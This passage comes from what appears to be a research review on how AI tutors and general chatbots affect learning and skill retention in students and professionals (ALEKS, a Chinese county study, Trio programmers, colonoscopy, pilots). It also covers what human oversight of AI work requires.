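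The tutors also differ in who starts the help. Khanmigo mostly waited for students to write, and most of them didn't. NUMI's tutor stepped in after mistakes, so the typical student with the mastery rule went through about two walkthroughs in one class without having to ask. A British trial, described in *Research Notes* from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, took a similar approach. Google and Eedi Labs added a tutoring model called LearnLM to a mathematics site. When a student's answer revealed a misconception, a chat opened, and a human tutor checked each message the model drafted before the student saw it. Oreopoulos and Low report that these students did at least as well as students with human tutors alone.

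Young children may need still more encouragement. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children who were supposed to use it on their own never did, even though their schools had set aside time for it. Adding a person to encourage them increased use, but Oreopoulos and Low say it didn't raise achievement. Getting students to open the program isn't enough if they use it too briefly or superficially to learn much.

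The children may sometimes have good reason to give up. In SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, a mother says that when her daughter stumbled over the word "usually", Amira, another AI reading tutor, had her spend time defining it. The girl already knew what the word meant and had only failed to read it. A tutor that offers help without being asked has to judge correctly what the student needs, while one that waits can let her decide.

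Withholding answers matters most for students who mainly want to finish. The Turkish trial is the only one of these that randomly assigned both kinds of tutor, and there the guarded version prevented nearly all of the harm. But restricting help does not always benefit students. Fischer and colleagues gave some of their 334 university students an AI tutor throughout the study period and made others read on their own first. The students with unrestricted access did significantly better. They were preparing for an exam with money at stake, so they had a reason to use the tutor to learn, which students filling in a practice sheet may not have had.

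This is the assistance dilemma again, and the answer seems to depend partly on the student's purpose. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite a 2024 study of programming courses, which found that students who asked a language model for explanations learned more, while those who asked it for solutions didn't. The study couldn't show that asking for explanations caused the learning, since better students may ask better questions. The mastery rule in NUMI was meant to give every student a reason to want the explanation, and the only sign of a lasting benefit from the AI tutor came with that rule in place.

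Some designers would rather have people motivate students. Koedinger, who helped to develop Cognitive Tutor, now uses AI models to alert remote human tutors when a struggling student is losing focus, and told Barshay, "We are having more success". Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in which the AI only advised human tutors during their sessions. Those tutors' students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the least experienced tutors improved most.

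The timing of the tests limits all of these findings. The Turkish and Harvard students took their tests almost immediately, and the NUMI students took theirs a week later. None of these trials has yet followed students for a year after they stopped using the tutor, as the North Carolina trial of ASSISTments did. The harm in Turkey may have been brief, since a student who learned little in one session could catch up while doing her next homework, though she might not if she used a chatbot for that too.

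## What happens to study when an answer-giving assistant is always at hand?

Many students let the assistant do the work. By September 2025, high-school and college students on ALEKS, an online mathematics program, were spending about 30% less time on problems they could paste into a chatbot than on problems they couldn't. It is harder to show that they learned less as a result. A large Chinese study found a steep fall in exam scores, but it wasn't randomized. Some randomized experiments have found harm, while others have found benefit or no effect.

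### A way around the tutor

A tutor's designers decide how much its last hint reveals, but they can't control what else is open on the student's screen. If the tutor doesn't give the answer, the student can paste the problem into an ordinary chatbot and copy the solution.

Copying answers from another program gets past Cognitive Tutor's safeguard against gaming the tutor. Hint requests and wrong guesses lower the tutor's estimate of what a student knows, but a copied answer counts as a correct first attempt. In the earlier worked example, three correct first attempts in a row were enough for the tutor to move the student on. She could finish a whole course by copying, with every skill marked as learned.

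Offering students a better tutor doesn't remove the temptation to ask for the answer. Free or cheap AI tutoring tools already exist in China, but *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports that most students in the county studied used general assistants that give quick answers.

### Less time on word problems

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of copying in ten years of ALEKS records, covering 3.2 million attempts at topics from fifth grade to college algebra. They couldn't see whether anyone had used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A word problem about rates or mixtures is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and type in the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen, which is much harder to delegate to a chatbot.

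One of the researchers sorted 100 problems by hand. A language model that agreed with 86% of those decisions then sorted the rest. The statistical model for each age group was

average log time = topic + quarter + β × W × Q

where W is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and Q is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The topic term allows for some topics taking longer than others. The quarter term absorbs anything that speeds up or slows down all problems at once, such as a redesigned screen or a weaker class of students. That leaves β, the extra change in word problems each quarter. For college students it was −0.0284, or about 2.8% less time per quarter. Over 11 quarters this compounds to e^(11 × −0.0284), or about 0.73 of the original time.

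| Age group | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the average time students spend on a word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three. The researchers think some students who now spend only seconds on a problem are pulling the average down.

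The percentages in the table are estimates for the end of the period. Averaged over all the quarters since ChatGPT's release, the fall was 10% in college and 14% in high school. Before the release, students in both groups had been getting slightly slower on word problems relative to graph problems, so the fall didn't continue an older trend.

### What the supervised tests rule out

More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS placement test to decide which mathematics course a new student can enter. Some students take it supervised at a testing center, and others take it unsupervised. Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed 12.2 million response times from these tests and found that unsupervised students' relative time on word problems fell by 11.6% after ChatGPT's release. Supervised students' relative time didn't change, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

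If students had become quicker at word problems, or if the company had made those problems easier, students would have been faster under supervision too, but they weren't. If they were simply hurrying when nobody was watching, they should have made more mistakes. Instead, on a small set of randomly assigned questions in unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% relative to graph problems. Students became faster and more accurate only when they could look things up. Friends, calculators and homework-help websites were around long before 2022, so AI is by far the most likely reason.

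The contrast is weaker evidence about homework, because nobody compared supervised and unsupervised practice. Students also weren't randomly assigned to have a proctor. A change in who took the unsupervised test could help explain the contrast, but only if it affected results on word problems and not on graph problems.

### Did the ALEKS students learn less?

Students usually first take the placement test unsupervised, practice in ALEKS, and then retake the test. ALEKS picks most questions to suit the student, which would distort a comparison over time, but it assigns one question in 30 at random. On the randomly assigned questions in supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems.

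A 25% fall in odds is smaller than it sounds. A student who gets 80% of questions right has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% right. (FutureEd describes a fall from about 80% to 60%, which would cut the odds by more than 60%.)

The estimate is also imprecise, because it comes from only 6,698 answers to 66 questions. The 95% interval runs from a 2% fall in odds to a 44% fall, so the student who used to get 80% right might now get anywhere from 69% to almost 80%. To see how often chance alone would produce a change this large, the researchers shuffled the "word problem" and "graph problem" labels 1,000 times. A change this large appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, or 2.7% when they shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty.

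Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains both the fall in supervised scores and the rise in unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have separate causes. Copying during the unsupervised test would be enough to raise those scores. Supervised scores could have fallen because of anything that made students worse at word problems but not at graphs, such as weaker reading after the pandemic. The records for this part of the study begin in mid-2020, so they include no students from before the pandemic for comparison.

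The practice times and test scores also come from different groups of students, so nobody can tell whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. It isn't clear which way this would bias them, since the company might want to warn people about chatbots but not to show that practice on its own product now teaches less. The ALEKS records are convincing evidence that students copy from AI, but only suggestive evidence that they know less as a result.

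### Exam scores in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues followed the same students from homework to exams. In June 2025, the education bureau of a county in central China asked 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it. The researchers matched the answers to school records from as far back as September 2022, and compared how users' results changed after they first used it with how results changed for students who never had.

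Six to ten months after they started using AI, students scored 18% higher on homework and finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64, but they scored 20% lower on monthly closed-book exams. The loss built up more slowly on the entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of work. Among students who had started at least two years earlier, it reached 24% on the high school exam and 18% on the college exam. Students who reported using AI for five or more hours a week scored 30% lower on the monthly exams, and those who reported an hour or less scored 5% lower.

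Homework also stopped telling teachers much. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher homework scores had lower exam scores.

These effects are very large. The 20% fall equals 1.4 SD, although averaging a student's marks across subjects narrows the spread of scores and so inflates that figure. In mathematics alone the loss was 0.84 SD, still enough to take a typical student down to about the 20th percentile. Yet Strömberg and colleagues estimate that users saved less than three hours a week on homework, or 5 to 6% of their total study time. They suggest that homework is unusually valuable practice, and that students who outsource it probably outsource other work and get less out of lessons. That may be right, but the losses are surprisingly large for such a small reduction in study time.

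Students also chose when to start using AI, and something else may have changed in their lives at the same time. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work in another part of China, and who might then turn to AI and also do worse at school. The researchers reply that only five students who weren't using AI ever had a fall of more than 20% within six months. This makes it very unlikely that such shocks explain the whole result, but Demombynes points out that smaller ones could have added to it.

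The starting dates are another weak point, because students either recalled them or looked up when they had registered for an app. Users and non-users had almost identical scores until the reported month, and then their scores diverged. That break is surprisingly clean for such imprecise dates, which makes the size of the result harder to believe than its direction.

The loss may also be shrinking. The loss five months after a student started fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, and it fell in the same way among a fixed group of early users. Students or teachers may be adapting.

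### Taking the assistant away

Neither the ALEKS records nor the Chinese ones show whether people become less willing to try without help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, everyone worked on 12 fraction problems. Some had a chat assistant running on GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

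| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is unreliable. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and people who couldn't do fractions could reach three with the assistant but not without it. This cutoff and an attention check removed 6 of the 191 people with AI and 43 of the 163 without it. If everyone removed is counted as solving none of the final problems, both groups average about 55%.

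In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based only on an attention check and three easy problems that everyone did before the assistant appeared. This removed about 12% of each group. They also gave the comparison group a panel of worked examples that disappeared when the assistant did, in case the sudden change on the screen was what put people off. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 percentage points (0.20 SD) but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant (p = 0.239).

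The reading experiment used practice questions for the SAT, a college admission test. Both differences were significant, though the sample was the smallest of the three. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

If skipped problems count as wrong, the extra skipping could account for about half of each gap. Some of the rest may come from lost practice, since people without the assistant had worked through all the earlier problems themselves. A session lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would last until the next day. No money depended on the answers, so people also had little reason to persist.

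### Why asking for answers may not be the cause

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant, and 61% said they had mainly asked for answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Asking for answers may have caused the lower score, but this comparison can't establish that, because people chose how to use the assistant.

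But people chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints. The groups had done about equally well on the first three problems, but three easy problems are a weak test of how conscientious someone is. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group, which had no assistant. Having an assistant and not using it is unlikely to teach anyone fractions, so this 12-point gap probably reflects what kind of people chose not to use it. The gap between people who asked for answers and the comparison group was also 12 points.

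There is better evidence that the way people use AI matters. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners away from having the AI do the work, for example with written advice or a requirement to take notes. In four, including the Turkish trial, those learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. In the other two, steering made no clear difference.

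### Experiments in which AI did no harm

Contractor and Reyes ran their own experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont in spring 2025. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in half of the computer labs, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT and other AI tools. On an unaided test straight afterwards, these students scored 0.28 SD higher than the others. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

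Some of the first gain may come from cheating, because students in the AI group admitted to breaking the test rules more often. Leaving out everyone who admitted it lowers the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later result doesn't have this problem.

In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) had 572 students study a new topic with or without AI and then take an exam without it. They found that AI had no overall effect on exam scores. According to Contractor and Reyes, some students also got written guidance on using AI, which led them to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their scores.

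Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 SD from AI. But many of those tested guarded tutors or other special versions, so the average is weak evidence of what students do with an ordinary chatbot at home.

### What students do with the time they save

The Middlebury students couldn't leave early by using AI. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, and those with AI spent a little less of it writing and a little more reading and searching. Only 9% of those who used ChatGPT had it do the work for them. A student at home can stop as soon as the homework is done, and the drop in time spent in ALEKS and in the Chinese county suggests that many do.

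The Chinese records fit this explanation. After more than five months with AI, 81% of users were finishing assignments in under 50 minutes, which hardly any non-users did. These users scored very low on exams. The rest took about as long as non-users and did about as well on exams, though they hadn't been better students than the faster users to begin with.

The newsletter essay *the 50 percent problem* rejects this as a reason for optimism and calls AI "fundamentally harmful" to learning. It cites Strömberg's reply to an inquiry that, after five months, only four students using AI still spent more than 65 minutes on homework. So AI almost eliminated the longest study times. But that count leaves out the much larger group who spent 50 to 65 minutes and kept pace with their classmates.

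Making everyone spend longer on homework might not help, because those students chose to keep working. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the students may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to learn from AI. If an hour were required, a student who only wants to finish could copy the answers in 20 minutes and do nothing for the other 40.

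## Does the evidence carry over from students to people at work?

The evidence carries over best when people at work are learning something new. Programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with an AI assistant understood it less well afterwards than programmers who worked without one. There is much less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have. The main study found that Polish doctors spotted fewer growths in unassisted colonoscopies after their clinics introduced AI, but a Norwegian study published in June 2026 found no lasting decline.

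### How work differs from school

A tutor's designers want students to learn, even if problems take longer to finish. A company that buys a coding assistant wants working code, so an assistant that withheld the answer would be of little use to it. The Navy's Digital Tutor did prepare people for a job, but recruits used it before they started work.

Students mostly acquire skills, while professionals mostly maintain them. A student who copies her homework may never learn algebra, but a doctor who relies on software may lose an ability she already had, which is deskilling in the strict sense. A skill that someone has used for 20 years may well be harder to lose than one she learned last week, so results from students could exaggerate the risk to professionals.

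Professionals are often beginners too. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that an expert in one area can still be forming her skills in another, such as a programming library she has never used. Results from students apply most directly to people in that position.

Workplaces also rarely test people without their tools. An employer usually sees only finished work, whereas a school can see at the next exam whether a student can work alone. The persistence experiments tested adults after taking away their assistant, but they used fractions and reading questions rather than tasks from the adults' jobs.

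### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with it and were told to work as fast as they could. Half, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could access their code and write a full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

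The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was 0.74 SD (p = .010). The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time, while everyone with AI finished.

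The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, so they had practiced this skill. Similarly, in the 1990 LISP experiments, people whose tutor had corrected them immediately were later worse at correcting themselves.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

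| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
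| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. But they chose how to use AI, and they may have been more curious or more able than the rest. Similar people in the group without AI probably scored above that group's average, so AI may have lowered even these 12 people's scores. The people who kept asking for fixes were also the slowest, which suggests that some of them were struggling from the start.

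The quiz came straight after the exercises, so the experiment can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio. It also tested a chat assistant that people had to ask for help, whereas newer coding agents edit the code directly. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm, because writing a question makes people think about the problem.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a small browser game. Some had an agent that edited their code, and others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Those with the agent produced more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 SD lower on questions about their own code.

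Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better because they started from better code. Balepur and colleagues report that this advantage reversed when they adjusted for the first version's accuracy. That adjustment is hard to interpret because the agent had made the first version more accurate, so the adjusted comparison is no longer randomized. Students with the agent said they understood their code less well but still preferred using the agent. The Turkish students, by contrast, hadn't noticed that the chatbot was hurting their learning.

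A survey of developers suggests which kinds of practice people lose when they use AI at work. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported reading less documentation, using a debugger less and learning fewer new languages when they worked with AI, but finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. These are the developers' impressions of their own work, and they don't show whether their skills changed.

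### When AI helped people learn

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that practicing with AI made adults better at writing without it. They gave people recruited online a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as using fewer words. In the first experiment, some of the 2,238 participants then practiced rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles for them, while others practiced alone or not at all.

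On a test without AI, people who had practiced with the tool scored 0.38 SD higher than those who had practiced alone, although they had typed about a quarter as much. Among those who came back a day later, the gap was 0.41 SD. In another experiment, with 2,997 people, the AI tool outperformed personal feedback from professional editors by 0.20 SD.

The last experiment, with 2,003 people, suggests why. Some participants read a letter that the AI had rewritten, without practicing, and did as well on the test as those who had used the tool. The letter served as a worked example, much as a bottom-out hint can.

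The programmers' result was probably different because practicing alone taught them more. In the first cover-letter experiment, people who had practiced alone were no better the next day than people who hadn't practiced, so AI replaced practice that had taught almost nothing. A programmer working alone gets an error message when her code fails, but someone writing a cover letter alone gets no such signal when the letter is dull. Lira and colleagues also note that people can see the principles in a finished letter at a glance, but may not be able to tell from a finished program how someone arrived at it.

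The test also favored the AI group, because GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the tool was built to apply. Tests that closely match the teaching tend to produce large effects. When human readers were asked which of two applicants they would rather interview, they chose letters from the AI group 54% of the time, compared with 50% for letters from people who had practiced alone. They had no preference between the AI group and the group with professional editors. The benefit seems real but smaller than the measured 0.38 SD, and people used the tool only once.

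AI can also help by commenting on what people do themselves, which makes it more like an old-fashioned tutor than an assistant that does the work for them. Fan describes a 2026 trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 SD.

### Evidence from real jobs

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarizes two studies of people at work. In one, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that call center workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. This is evidence against dependence, at least in a job where the assistant suggests replies that a worker can remember and reuse.

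The other study, by Autor and colleagues, was a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. The lawyers wrote better drafts while they had AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group, but junior lawyers on average did not. The juniors' scores were also more spread out, with more good ones and more poor ones. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. According to the registration of what appears to be the same trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, raters would grade the work without knowing who had used AI.

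If that pattern holds, experience helps people learn from AI, perhaps because experienced people, such as senior lawyers, can tell what is good about a draft. People early in their careers, whose situation is closest to a student's, would then be at greater risk.

### Ten thousand competitive programmers

Yao's own study covers years of practice instead of hours or months. It follows 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practice on puzzles and enter rated contests. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from practice records. Someone who pastes in AI solutions should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into one score.

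Among users who had not reached the finals of the main international contests for college or high-school students, which ban AI in both the finals and the qualifying rounds, a score one standard deviation higher went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller. The average gain across all users was 300 points. Among finalists, there was no clear relationship between the score and rating gain. Among college finalists who had started competing since mid-2021, those whose practice had shifted further toward the AI pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems.

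Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice, while others use it to get more out of practice. Qualifying rounds without AI eliminate the first group, so the finalists are mostly people who learn from AI. This fits the experiments, in which people who asked for explanations did better than those who asked for answers.

The evidence for it is fragile, though. The difference between finalists and others is barely significant (p = .048), and Yao calls it only suggestive because finalists were more likely to drop out of the data. The result for recent college finalists comes from only 67 people. Coaching and university teams could also explain why practice style mattered less for finalists.

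The score may not measure AI use very well either. Established users didn't change how they practiced when ChatGPT came out. Recent entrants succeeded on the first attempt more often than people who had started before 2019, but not on the easiest problems, where AI was most likely to get the answer right. If the score is a poor measure of AI use, the real relationship could be stronger than 18 points, or the 18 points could have little to do with AI.

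### Do experienced doctors lose their eye?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

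The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were about as common in both periods, so any growths that doctors missed were probably mostly less serious.

This study was observational and had no comparison group of centers without AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review that found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, lists seasonal changes, longer trends and differences between patients as possible explanations for the lower detection rate. Patients in the later period were somewhat younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period.

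The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger in centers that started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But chance would produce the same pattern, because a center that happened to have an unusually good autumn would probably do worse in winter anyway.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Earlier research found that doctors' eyes move around the screen less when AI is on, and that habit could carry over to when it is off. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. They don't consider this shift harmful in itself, provided hospitals keep up the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with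 the letter, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as "hypothesis-generating".

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) then followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | What counted as a find | Before AI | While AI was in use | After AI was removed |
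|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Any adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% (AI-free days) | Not measured |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% (with AI) | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% (with AI) | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after AI as before it. The 95% interval for the change in their odds of a find runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, which excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate but not a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days.

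The two results may not conflict. The Norwegian study excluded polyps under 5 mm, and these may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. AI also didn't raise the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but the gain didn't last. Most of the apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% comes from a change in who did the examinations, because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did very few in the last phase. The researchers found practically no change when they compared each doctor with her own earlier record. The doctors had also gained well over a year's experience, which one might expect to improve their results. The study had no group that never had AI, so nobody can tell whether AI held that improvement back.

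Two smaller studies are more favorable to AI. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which the Norwegian researchers discuss, found that unassisted detection rates did not fall over three years after AI was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with AI did better once they worked independently than doctors trained without it, though the comparison involved only six doctors.

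### What happened to pilots' skills

Airline pilots worked with automation long before doctors did. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation weakens manual flying. In the study, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Long-haul pilots fly fewer flights and also use a lot of automation, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

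In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested the hand skills and reasoning of 16 airline pilots separately, using a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane fairly well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

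The study tested only sixteen pilots and did not compare them with pilots who had never used automation. But if reasoning fades faster than hand skills, that is a concern for office work, where people mostly hand reasoning over to AI. Colonoscopy falls between reasoning and hand skills, since spotting a polyp depends heavily on visual attention.

### What usage data leave out

AI companies have far more data on how people use AI than any of these researchers had, but Fan argues that such data can't settle whether people are losing skills, because they mostly show people using skills they already have. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, draws on more than four million conversations, and many of the users are skilled professionals. It records what people ask for and whether they work with the assistant or hand the task over, but not what they could do alone before or after using AI.

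Fan distinguishes the stock of skill people already have from the formation of new skill, and calls the difference the "stock–formation gap". If a company's output rises after it adopts AI, its junior staff may be learning faster, learning nothing, or doing a job that no longer requires the skill, and the output figures would look the same in all three cases. Experiments do measure learning, but usually with between a few dozen and about a thousand people, most of them students or beginners.

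The gap in evidence is largest for general assistants. Developers of tutoring software have long compared their records of students' steps with later test results. Researchers could study learning on ALEKS and Codeforces only because those platforms also have built-in tests or ratings. An ordinary chatbot has no similar measure, although coursework makes up about one in eight conversations on one major assistant.

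Fan proposes asking users for permission to link their conversations to tests they take without AI, including later tests and tests on new kinds of problems. Researchers would also randomly vary whether the assistant gives answers, hints or feedback. An employer could run a version of this with new staff if it were willing to let some of them work more slowly for a while.

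## What does overseeing AI require of people, and can it be taught and kept?

Overseeing AI takes knowledge of the subject and skill at finding mistakes, and people can learn both. In two experiments with tutoring software, learners who practiced finding and fixing errors did better about a week later than learners who hadn't, although similar lessons have made no difference elsewhere. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who learn or work with AI become worse at checking it. The argument that they will, and that it matters, has several steps. The step most open to doubt is that only people can do the checking, since proof software already checks some of AI's mathematics.

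### Noticing, diagnosing, correcting and trusting

Oversight capacity is people's ability to notice, diagnose and correct errors in an AI system's work. Overseers also have to know when to rely on the system without checking, because checking everything can take as long as doing the work themselves.

Noticing an error sometimes takes much less skill than doing the task. Suppose an assistant gives x = 7/3 as the solution to the equation from the first section, 3(2x − 5) = 9. Anyone who can do arithmetic can reject this answer, even without knowing how to solve equations, by substituting 7/3 for x on the left-hand side and getting −1 instead of 9.

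But this check doesn't show which step went wrong. To diagnose the error, she has to see that the assistant multiplied only the 2x by 3, which takes the same rule she would use to solve the equation herself. She also needs the rule to correct the error, unless she hands the problem back to the assistant and checks the new answer the same way.

Most work has no such check. A contract summary that omits the early termination clause reads just as smoothly as one that includes it, and only a reader who expects the clause will notice that it's missing. Noticing such an omission takes nearly as much knowledge as writing the summary.

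Experts can also get more out of an AI system that makes mistakes. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on using GPT-5 for a proof in quantum complexity theory. When the model got something wrong, Aaronson explained how he knew, and after several rounds it produced an idea he could use. He called the model helpful "if you otherwise know what you're doing".

Knowing when to trust a system depends mostly on its record with similar work. A manager can read that record without being able to do the work, but someone had to find the system's earlier errors to create it.

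Even skilled checkers can miss errors, especially when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target object. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who check an AI system that is nearly always correct may also miss many of its errors, and they would miss a larger share as the system improved.

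### A tutor that let errors stand

Most tutoring systems point out a mistake before the learner has had a chance to notice it. In *Fostering the Intelligent Novice* (2005), Santosh Mathan and Kenneth Koedinger describe one they built that gave learners that chance. It taught beginners to write spreadsheet formulas, including ones that still work when copied to other cells.

Copying spreadsheet formulas is a common source of errors. Suppose column A lists prices and cell B1 holds a tax rate. The formula =A2\*B1 gives the right tax on the first price. If the learner copies it one row down, the spreadsheet changes it to =A3\*B2, which takes the tax rate from the wrong cell. She should have typed B$1, because the dollar sign keeps the row fixed.

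One version of the tutor stepped in as soon as a learner entered a faulty formula. The other let her copy the formula and see the wrong numbers, so she had a chance to notice the mistake and fix it on her own. If she tried to move on to the next problem instead, the tutor coached her through finding the error, working out its cause and repairing it.

Learners who used the second version did better right after the training and on a later test. They also understood the ideas better and handled unfamiliar problems better. Schooler and Anderson found in 1990 that people who got instant corrections were worse at fixing their own errors the next day. Mathan and Koedinger's result suggests that a tutor can avoid this problem without leaving beginners to struggle on their own.

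The second version both delayed the correction and taught people how to look for errors, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The learners were also checking their own formulas, which is easier than checking someone else's because they knew what they had been trying to do.

### Other people's mistakes

Working with erroneous examples is closer to overseeing AI, because the student finds, explains and corrects an error in someone else's solution.

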